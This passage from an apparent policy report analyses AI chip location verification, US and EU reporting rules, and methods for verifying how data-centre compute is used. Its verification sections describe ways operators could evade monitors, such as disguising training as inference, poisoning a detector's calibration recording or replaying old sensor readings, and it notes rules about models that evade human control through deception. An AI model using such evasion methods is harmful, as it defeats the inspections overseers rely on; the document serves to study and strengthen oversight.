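The bill is likely to become law but has not yet. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a much better chance as part of this one than they would alone. Negotiators can still remove them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to strip a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Both chambers must also pass the final text, and the president must sign it.

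### Feasibility, security and privacy

The chip industry's trade association doubted that the bill's tracking requirements were feasible and called them "new" and "untested". Representative Bill Foster disagreed, based on private conversations with Nvidia's representatives. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), he said they never put anything in writing but reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this".

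Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's side of the argument, because a company that offers customers a tool for verifying the location of their chips can't easily claim that such verification is impossible. But it is fair to call ping-based verification "untested" as an enforcement tool. Avellar and Grunewald classify it as novel, meaning that nobody currently uses it to verify export controls, although they think it could be introduced in about a year with existing technology. A trial on several thousand chips, with testers trying to mislead the system about some of them, would provide more evidence than further statements from either side.

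Nvidia objects on security grounds to governments putting "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware" in chips. An attacker who found a way to use such a feature could disable a hospital's computers or steal a company's data. In reply, Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The Center, which supports the bill, describes this as an explicit ban, but the quoted words only establish that the bill does not require such features. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, though it has given every sign that it does not want to.

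The clause addresses the main security complaint, since a chip that only signs a number is much less dangerous than one that can be shut down remotely. It also removes the feature most useful for stopping a dangerous project. IAPS had suggested that a chip might stop working or slow down if nobody could verify its location, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and the Compute Pause Button both include something similar. Congress would be making location checks acceptable partly by promising that they won't lead to this kind of control. A later government that wanted such control would have to pass another law and explain why the promise no longer held.

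Some data centres keep their chips disconnected from the internet for security, so these chips cannot answer a landmark server. The bill's supporters point out that owners could accept on-site audits instead, as the Center for AI Safety notes. This is reasonable for a bank or a military contractor, but verification at the most secretive sites would then depend entirely on inspections, and Rehman objects that the March version requires only "periodic" ones. An operator that knows roughly when inspectors are coming has time to move chips in or out. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced visits, which the bill does not prevent.

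The privacy objection is easier to answer for a single ping than for a whole system. A ping reveals a chip's identity and approximate distance from a server, but not its exact location or the data it is processing, as Transformer's article explains. IAPS adds that owners would use the system to make claims that others could check, and that no one could use it to monitor a chip without the owner's involvement. Companies, not officials, would be responsible for proving where their chips are.

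A large collection of such results is more sensitive, because a database listing who owns each chip and roughly where it is would interest competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive Fleet Intelligence data outside audits. A simple way to limit the risk would be to store only whether a chip passed, and keep detailed timings only for cases under investigation. Export enforcement could work well on that basis, but safety oversight would lose some information about where large clusters are forming, so the best rules about what to keep would differ between the two.

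Enforcement also burdens honest customers. Speaking mainly about the November licensing rule, Rudometkin told Martin that his Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". IAPS argues that location checks could give governments less reason to restrict exports to a whole country, because customers could prove where their chips are. So far the United States has added the checks and the country restrictions at about the same time, so Malaysian buyers have yet to see that benefit.

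### Using location checks for safety

A safety regulator could use these tools to answer only one of its four questions, where the compute is, and the bill and Nvidia's requirement cover only chips abroad. In the examples from the discussion of cloud rules, the Malaysian provider that rents 2,000 H100s to a Beijing company's subsidiary would have to show that its chips were still in Malaysia, if the checks covered older models. It could do so truthfully while the subsidiary used all of them. The laboratory with 100,000 chips in Texas and the American cloud company that rents chips in Virginia to the French start-up would not have to prove anything.

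The signature identifies a chip but not its user. Ownership records could connect the chip to a company, but even perfect precision would not reveal a remote user in another country. CSET's accuracy figure therefore matters less for rented compute than for smuggled chips.

IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to look for large numbers of active chips in one region, because those chips might be training a model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold for clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. If that many chips replied from the same area, a regulator would know where to start investigating. But location data accurate only to within 20 miles cannot distinguish one enormous cluster from ten smaller ones run by different companies.

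The technique could also locate chips inside the United States. A landmark server in Dallas could time a chip in Texas just as easily as one in Singapore times a chip in Johor. American regulators would need new legal authority to do this, and they might benefit less from it, because the biggest domestic data centres are hard to hide and their owners often announce them. The check would be more useful for confirming that a company had declared every site where it keeps chips, provided that the regulator also had a registry of the chips the company had bought.

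Ping-based verification may suit safety agreements better than anti-smuggling work. A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is close to where its owner says it is, while silence or a slow reply proves very little. Smugglers have no reason to cooperate, but a government that had agreed to keep its AI chips in declared data centres would want to prove that it was complying. It could do so without showing foreign officials what the chips were computing. The other side would still need satellites, inspections or intelligence to search for undeclared chips.

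Such an agreement would also need chips whose signatures both sides trusted. That would be harder to arrange than trusted timing, since each country could measure the delay from its own landmark servers. A government would trust signatures from Nvidia's chips only if it believed the company had not given Washington copies of the secret keys.

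## Reporting on training runs and data centres

In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting rule for American companies that train very large models or build very large clusters in the United States. The rule was meant to carry out President Biden's AI order of October 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*). The order relied on emergency powers against cyberattacks to cover foreign cloud customers, as Biden told Congress in a message (*House Document 118-75*). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep industry ready to supply national defence, to cover American companies.

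### What companies would have reported

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Their developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

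BIS's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reports. It covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations and acquisitions of clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and very fast internal connections. A company that had done either in the past quarter, or planned to within six months, would have to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

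The questions were closer to safety researchers' concerns than anything in BIS's chip rules. BIS wanted test results on whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons. Its definition of a dangerous capability included evading human control through deception, a possibility BIS did not discuss in the diffusion rule it wrote four months later.

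BIS was less thorough about hardware. Its list of topics for follow-up questions does not mention a cluster's location, even though the order required companies to report it. The list was open-ended, so BIS could still have asked about location.

The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. This scope is almost the reverse of that of the November 2026 rule on rented compute. The laboratory with 100,000 H100s in Texas, which the export rules barely affect, would have had to report its training runs, but the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company would not.

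If a laboratory rented its chips, BIS would have received a report on the cluster from the cloud company and a report on the training run from the laboratory. If no reported run matched a large cluster, officials would have had a reason to ask how the cluster was being used. A laboratory that owned its data centre would have filed both reports itself, so they would have been a much weaker check on each other.

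### How much the thresholds would catch

The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. At the training rate used earlier, about 40% of full speed, a cluster of that size needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could complete the same run in about 116 days, and its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

A month-long run could also have started and finished between two notices. If the Texas laboratory had decided on 20 July to train a model throughout August, its next notice would have been due on 15 October, and BIS might not have received answers about safety tests until late November. Companies usually plan runs of this size further ahead, in which case the six-month forecast would have given BIS advance warning. But the proposal had no procedure for delaying a run that worried officials.

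In 2024 BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and said that virtually no model then in use had passed 10^26 operations. Far more hardware would qualify now. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing power implies a total of around 22 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough for about 220 clusters of threshold size, but the real number must be lower because some sites are much larger than the threshold and many chips are in sites below it. At the end of 2025, xAI alone had enough compute for six such clusters, and could have reached 10^26 FLOP in under five days by using all of it on one run.

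BIS planned to update the thresholds as technology advanced. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to using compute thresholds at all.

### A defence law used for safety questions

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony to carry out the Act. The section explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS already surveyed other industries under this power and planned to add AI reporting to its survey programme. BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or at least 330 hours each if 15 had to report.

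Because of this legal basis, BIS had to present its safety questions as questions about defence supply. Military contractors would want to build advanced models into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know who could make such models. It also needed the results of safety tests, because an unreliable model could cause a deadly accident, and information about security, because an attacker could steal or sabotage a model. Adversaries might use similar models, so the defence industry had to know about their dangerous capabilities.

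The reasoning is coherent, but it supports faster AI development as much as safer development. BIS said the reports would help it decide whether "action is necessary to stimulate development" of these models. An official who learned from the reports that an American laboratory was falling behind could have used them to argue for subsidies.

Critics said the administration was stretching a defence law to regulate a civilian technology. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, stressed that the Act was a Cold War law about national defence, and that worries about discrimination and lost jobs had also motivated the order. This is a fair objection to using the Act for the whole order, but a weaker one to using it for the reporting duties, which concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

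A more serious problem is that almost any important technology might someday be useful to the military. If that were enough to justify reporting requirements, the Act would let the government demand regular reports from nearly every industry. The broad wording of section 705 probably supported a one-off survey, and BIS had already sent a mandatory one to AI developers on 26 January 2024. Permanent quarterly reporting on the safety of commercial products went further. The next administration revoked the order before any court had to decide whether section 705 allowed this.

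Even if the reporting rule was lawful, it gave BIS little power to act on what it learned. The penalty for wilfully refusing to answer is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. BIS's proposal relied on written answers rather than the power to inspect premises, which could have been more useful because it would let officials check a company's figures against the equipment in its data centre.

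The Act also keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This confidentiality would have made companies more willing to share test results, but other governments could not have used the reports to check that American laboratories were keeping an agreement. Some governments already distrusted the order. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission thought the order would strengthen American dominance by holding back AI in other countries.

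### From mandatory reports to voluntary access

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as still unfinished in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order two months later, on the day he took office. BIS appears never to have finalised the rule, and it is unclear whether the agency formally withdrew it.

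The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but it did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS had also cited a 2012 order that gives the Commerce Department general authority to use the Act. A later president could therefore restart the surveys quickly, provided Congress keeps renewing section 705.

The Trump administration instead chose voluntary cooperation. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two main parts of the executive order of 2 June 2026: a cybersecurity programme and the voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" before their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order does not impose formal licensing or preclearance.

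An earlier draft reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled that draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, and the signed order cut the period to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). This counts against the claim that competition gets safety tools built. Competition with China helped create pressure for chip tracking, but here it shortened the time the government has to examine a new model.

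Early access is useful for testing, and officials may learn more from 30 days with a finished model than from a quarterly questionnaire. But the access begins only after training, and because the 30 days are tied to a public release, they don't apply to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research.

### Approved data centres abroad

While BIS was proposing to ask American developers about their models, it was also setting up a scheme to collect information from foreign data centres about their chips. In October 2024 it allowed data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries to become validated end users, which could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The diffusion rule later expanded the privileges of validated end users.

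In return, as Avellar and Grunewald note, it had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. It also had to let American officials visit. An inspector could check the chips in the racks against the latest log and compare that log with earlier reports to see what had moved.

Under the scheme, BIS would have known which chips an approved data centre in the Gulf held, but little about the models its customers trained. The reporting rule would have told it about models trained in Texas and their safety tests, but would not have given it a list of the chips. A safety regulator needs both kinds of record for the same building. The inventory log is easy to apply in the United States, because it consists of serial numbers and dates and does not depend on who owns the data centre. But BIS could demand the log abroad because buyers there needed export approval to get American chips, and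 a company in Texas does not.

### Laws written for safety

The European Union and two American states have adopted reporting laws aimed at the risks of AI itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies allocate compute before training begins, so a notice can arrive while a run is still under way. The developer must also test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

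The duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, whatever the developer's nationality and wherever the chips are. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable whether the duties cover models that a company uses only internally.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. All developers of covered models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement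 agency, within 24 hours. Developers above the revenue threshold also send the Office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The federal early-access order may not cover those risks.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both state laws face federal opposition. WilmerHale also describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to counter state regulation of AI.

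| Instrument and status in early December 2026 | What triggers it | What the authority learns | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS reporting rule (proposed in 2024, apparently never finalised) | A run above 10^26 FLOP or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Training plans, weight security, safety tests, new clusters | BIS |
| Data-centre validated end users (opened in October 2024) | A foreign operator applies for approval | Chip inventories twice a year | BIS |
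| EU AI Act (in force) | A model above 10^25 FLOP | That the model exists, its risks, serious incidents | European Commission |
| California law (in force) | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Incidents and, from large developers, risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York law (due January 2027) | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Safety plans and incidents | Department of Financial Services |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Plans before development begins | A new Department of AI |

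Neither state law requires a developer to give notice before a large training run, and none of the three laws in the table requires the owner of a large cluster to register it. In that respect, a safety regulator would have learned more from the abandoned BIS rule than from the safety laws.

### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.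 Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model.

The laboratory in Texas could pass 10^25 operations in about three days. A quarterly report would come far too late, so the department would need to review the laboratory's plans before the run began.

The permanent ban would cover superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as being able to automate AI research, regardless of how much compute was used to develop it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' description, current models already have some of these traits. If so, the ban would apply to existing models, and chip records would be of limited help in enforcing it. Records would be more useful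 for enforcing the pause, since a company that ignored it would still need a large cluster.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, lists export controls, the tools BIS uses, as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad. Their bill would also direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements.

Sanders had made a similar proposal in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, it would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from AI, including from existential risks. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement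 likewise offers chips only to countries that regulate AI, but under the bill, American companies also couldn't resume building data centres until Congress regulated them.

The U.S. Senate draft defines AI data centres partly by power use, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, or roughly 20,000 H100s. This is about a fifth of BIS's cluster threshold. Power is a cruder measure than operations per second, but an electricity company can report it without asking the developer for information.

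Two other bills sought to address the information problem. In late 2024 a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616 in the U.S. Congress. It would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department and used the same threshold of 10^20 operations a second for data centres. The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would place a testing programme in the Energy Department. Its plan for permanent oversight would have to include proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud services, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Romney bill expired with that Congress, and none of the others had become law by early December 2026.

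### Which way the borrowing went

If the groundwork argument is right, safety laws should already have borrowed something from export control. The compute threshold is the most visible feature they share, but export control mostly borrowed it from safety policy. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for safety reporting, and BIS then used it to decide which model weights needed an export licence. California's definition repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

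BIS itself is better evidence for the argument. When the White House needed an agency to collect reports from American developers, it chose the department that already ran the chip controls, where BIS already had survey staff and procedures. BIS also took the rule's definition of "knowledge" from the export regulations. Reusing an existing institution let BIS send out the first survey within three months of the order. However, the legal authority had to come from elsewhere, and the arrangement lasted less than 15 months.

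California came close to reusing export-control tools more substantially. Its earlier safety bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second to check any customer renting enough compute to train a very large model. Operators would have recorded the customer's identity, source of payment and IP addresses, much as the federal government had proposed for foreign cloud customers. The bill applied those checks to Americans too, and required operators to be able to shut down a customer's work. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. The law that California adopted a year later has no customer checks.

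With fairly small changes to the text, lawmakers can extend a tool written against foreigners to cover everyone, but they have found it much harder to get the result enacted. The laws that did pass gave responsibility to the European Commission, an emergency office and a financial regulator, none of which had any part in American chip controls.

These reporting duties are evidence against the fourth premise of the groundwork argument, at least for reporting, because governments wrote them without needing competition with China as a reason. They are weaker evidence about hardware, because all three laws rely on the developer's own figure for training compute and so have not yet needed a chip registry or an inspector. To check that figure for the laboratory in Texas, California would need to know how many chips the company had and how long they had been running. BIS already asks approved data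 centres abroad how many chips they have, but no American law requires the Texas laboratory to provide that number.

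## What the tools do not reveal about how compute is used

Export records can look the same for two clusters with very different uses. Suppose two companies each own 10,000 H100s in Malaysia. Both bought their chips lawfully, neither has Chinese owners or customers, and every chip passes its location check. One company uses its cluster to run a chatbot. The other is training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and the run will pass 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

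Safety overseers have to tell these clusters apart, but an export official can close both cases after verifying the owner and location. The second premise of the groundwork argument, that the two purposes need much of the same knowledge, is weakest here. The third premise, that governments can redirect the tools at an acceptable cost, depends on how much extra work it takes to find out what the chips are being used for.

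### Telling training from other work

Training and inference (running a finished model) put different loads on a chip. In both, the chip runs the model on data, but in training it also calculates how the model's parameters should change and then updates them. The update depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, so the chip's power use dips briefly during each update.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could detect this pattern. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

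They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of them, a detector trained only on the other disguises still caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added parameters into a stream of ordinary inference, and the detector caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to check for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. At those speeds, the 29-day run in Malaysia would take 40 to 94 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

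*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records the chip's supply current during permitted work and later flags any current that looks different. On one H200, the system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

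An operator can defeat this method by corrupting the initial calibration recording. In Kimpson's data, adding about 90 seconds of training to a half-hour recording made the system miss one form of hidden training completely. The system still caught undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so an inspector who tested it only on those would think it was working.

Both experiments used a single chip. If each of 10,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine readings from many chips.

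Chips also have sensors for their own power use and temperature, and those readings would be much cheaper to collect. But software under the operator's control reads the sensors, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could replay old readings from permitted work. An outside probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and probably keep watch on site.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a cluster was training a model, not whether that model translates text or designs pathogens. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model attempts many tasks and the developer updates it according to the results, so much of the computing is inference. Ansari warns that the physical signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate.

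### Proving what code ran

A chip can sign a statement about its software as well as replies to location checks. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects code and data even from the computer's operator. When a program loads, the chip computes and signs a short fingerprint of the code. An inspector can compare that fingerprint with the one for an approved program without seeing the developer's data or model weights.

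Nvidia built this feature to protect cloud customers' data, but it does not protect the chip from physical attack by its owner. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that no version was ready to cover a large cluster. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into SGX, Intel's similar technology for ordinary processors.

Two rival governments that signed an agreement on AI compute would each want to check the other's computing without revealing their own secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a scheme based on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix the content of data without revealing it. The developer's hardware produces commitments to the code, data and weights as it runs. Later, the developer loads the originals into a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard. Software there confirms that the originals match the commitments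 and tests whether the work followed the rules. Only the result leaves the building.

### Repeating part of a training run

An inspector can also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks an interval, starts from the earlier copy, trains on the same data and checks whether the result is close to the next copy. Repeating 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about three days.

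This can confirm a declared run but cannot rule out a secret one. To rule one out, the operator would have to account for enough of its chips' time that too little remained for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method compute accounting. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days on H100s, and the Malaysian cluster provides 3.65 million chip-days a year. Its owner would have to account for more than 92% of that time before an inspector could rule out a hidden run of that size.

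The calculation gets harder when several clusters can work together. Five companies could each account for 98% of their chips' time, and the remaining 2% from each could together be enough for the run.

An inspector can't rerun a developer's computation without the developer's weights and data. This requires computers that both parties trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Ansari judges that proof-of-training methods still need research.

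### Limiting and recording network traffic

When thousands of chips train one model together, they must constantly exchange updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of updates is two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a chatbot's thousand-word answer is a few kilobytes. An inspector could therefore allow inference but obstruct training by limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips.

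*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Working alone, one such group of H100s would need more than six years to complete 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code.

However, researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by current standards, but a bandwidth limit chosen today might become ineffective while the chips it restricts are still in use.

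Inspectors could also record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture everything entering or leaving a data centre for later checks. The paper leaves open how to decide whether operators' declared work is allowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats network taps as one part of a larger system that also includes on-chip mechanisms, re-running parts of workloads, power sensors and whistleblower programmes.

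The whistleblower programmes may be the quickest way to tell the two clusters in Malaysia apart. The engineers know what they are training, and a government can set up interviews and legal protection without waiting for hardware. But *Verification for International AI Governance* describes people as too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

### How long this would take

In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* judged that governments could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, and doubted that measurements such as power use would work against a well-resourced government. The 2026 experiments are encouraging on that last point, although Kimpson did not test an operator who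 kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector.

The time needed to deploy verification equipment depends mainly on whether it is built into the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that companies could design, build and install separate devices, such as network monitors, in as little as several months. New features inside AI chips would take years. For a secure counter of a chip's operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips have it. A project that began in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. If leading developers cross dangerous thresholds in 2027 or 2028, as the forecast cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues suggests, only separate devices and human inspectors could be ready by then.

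How secure the equipment has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari argues that it should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find, but need not be tamper-proof. A government with a specialised laboratory can probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Ansari is more worried about someone inserting a weakness during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run.

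This standard suits an agreement whose members admit inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency works similarly. It is much less useful against smugglers, because traces of tampering don't matter if nobody examines the chip. An export enforcer therefore needs chips that are harder to break into than those a treaty inspector needs, at least where both rely on the chip itself.

### What export enforcement could supply

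| Step | What export enforcement could supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying work by power draw | Inspection rights at approved foreign data centres | Probes, and tests on whole clusters |
| Proving what code ran | Chip identities and signing keys | Coverage of whole clusters, and keys that rival governments trust |
| Partly repeating a training run | Chip inventories, for calculating total computing time | Training logs and a neutral data centre |
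| Limiting traffic between chips | Very little | Agreed limits that still work as training methods change |
| Recording outside traffic | Very little | A working device and rules for judging the records |

Chip inventories are the most useful export-control tool for safety oversight. Compute accounting fails if the inspector doesn't know how many chips the operator has, because 1,000 unlisted H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about ten months, even if the records for every other chip were perfect. A registry built to catch smugglers could supply the chip count with almost no changes.

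Attestation is a weaker example of reuse because Nvidia developed the relevant features for cloud security, and export enforcers are borrowing them just as a safety regulator would. Wider use in location checks might still help, since attackers would have a reason to look for flaws and Nvidia would have a reason to fix them.

Ansari describes a proposal, from a BIS request for comment, to limit communication between chips to under one gigabyte a second outside an approved group. This would have made it harder for a foreign buyer to assemble a large training cluster from smaller purchases. Ansari considers such limits speculative when they are built into the chip, but says external limits on a cluster's network are closer to being ready.

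The second premise therefore holds for counting and identifying chips, but mostly fails for determining how they are used. The third premise is doubtful because the missing parts are expensive and no export law requires anyone to pay for them.

### Laboratories outside export law

The laboratory with 100,000 H100s in Texas can buy chips, train a model and use it internally without exporting anything. The largest American developers train most of their models in the United States, so export-control law applies least to the companies with the most capable systems.

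Export law reaches domestic AI developers in limited ways, through restrictions on foreign nationals' access, such as the June order against Anthropic, and through reports on chips sent abroad. These measures cover only foreign people and sites, and a developer can avoid the reports by keeping its chips in the country.

Most American-designed AI chips are made in Taiwan and enter the United States as imports, which are governed by customs law rather than export law. The 25% tariff of January 2026 shows that the US government is willing to treat advanced chips separately at the border. Ansari notes that analysts can already trace chip flows through trade data. Requiring customs forms to list serial numbers and the first American owner could start a domestic registry, although it would miss chips made domestically and would need a rule to cover later sales.

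Even so, such a registry would only put the Texas laboratory in the same position as the two clusters in Malaysia. The government would know where the laboratory's chips were, but would need further authority to install probes, inspect training logs or interview staff. Congress could grant that authority, and a state could do so within its own territory, but neither could grant it by amending the definition of an export.

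### Chips outside the system

Many of the world's AI chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Those 3.36 million chips would be enough for more than 300 clusters the size of those in Malaysia, though many of them are probably spread across ordinary businesses.

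Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show which buildings they are in. Epoch's separate survey of data centres, which covered only the biggest facilities, had identified the sites of just 15% of the chips.

A rule for new chips cannot add security features to older ones. Separate devices can help, because a power probe does not rely on features built into the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a secure processor that could sit beside a chip and monitor it, and estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. However, inspectors would have to find the chips before attaching either device.

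Chips that China designs and makes raise a different problem. BIS's warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips does not give the agency a list of the chips or a way to inspect them. Nvidia cannot issue keys for these chips or monitor their location. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that adding new security features to chips might require Huawei's active participation, but Washington can hardly demand that while trying to restrict the company.

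How much this gap matters depends on how good Chinese chips are. Ansari found one assessment that describes Chinese chipmaking as "generations behind" in key areas and another that says some domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs. If the second is right, an oversight system built on Nvidia's records would gradually cover less of Chinese AI development. Power probes and network monitors would suit an agreement better, since inspectors could use them on either country's chips.

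### Whether compute still indicates risk

All of these methods rely on dangerous models needing a lot of compute, but better algorithms steadily reduce the amount needed. If it fell by half each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much in three years, and either cluster in Malaysia could train it in under four days.

Developers can also keep a model's training run below a fixed threshold by using another model to train it. Ansari describes a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller one below the threshold that can have similar abilities. Adapting an existing model to a new task typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for its original training, so regulators would struggle to track everyone who does it.

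More computing now also goes into running models. Since late 2024, leading developers have sold reasoning models, which do extra computing on a problem before they answer. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. In Epoch AI's data, the faster progress also coincides with greater use of reinforcement learning.

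A cluster doing inference might be more dangerous than one doing training if, instead of serving a chatbot, it ran thousands of copies of a capable model to search for software flaws or improve the next model. A regulator that checked only for training would approve the inference cluster.

Regulators can still use the amount of compute to decide which laboratories to examine, because a laboratory with 100,000 chips can do more of almost everything than one with 100. But the amount does not indicate how dangerous a particular model is, so they would also need to test the model.

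### A limit based on text prediction

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down together, which raised the question of how to measure their speed. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers do this by comparing their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

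The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Its perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

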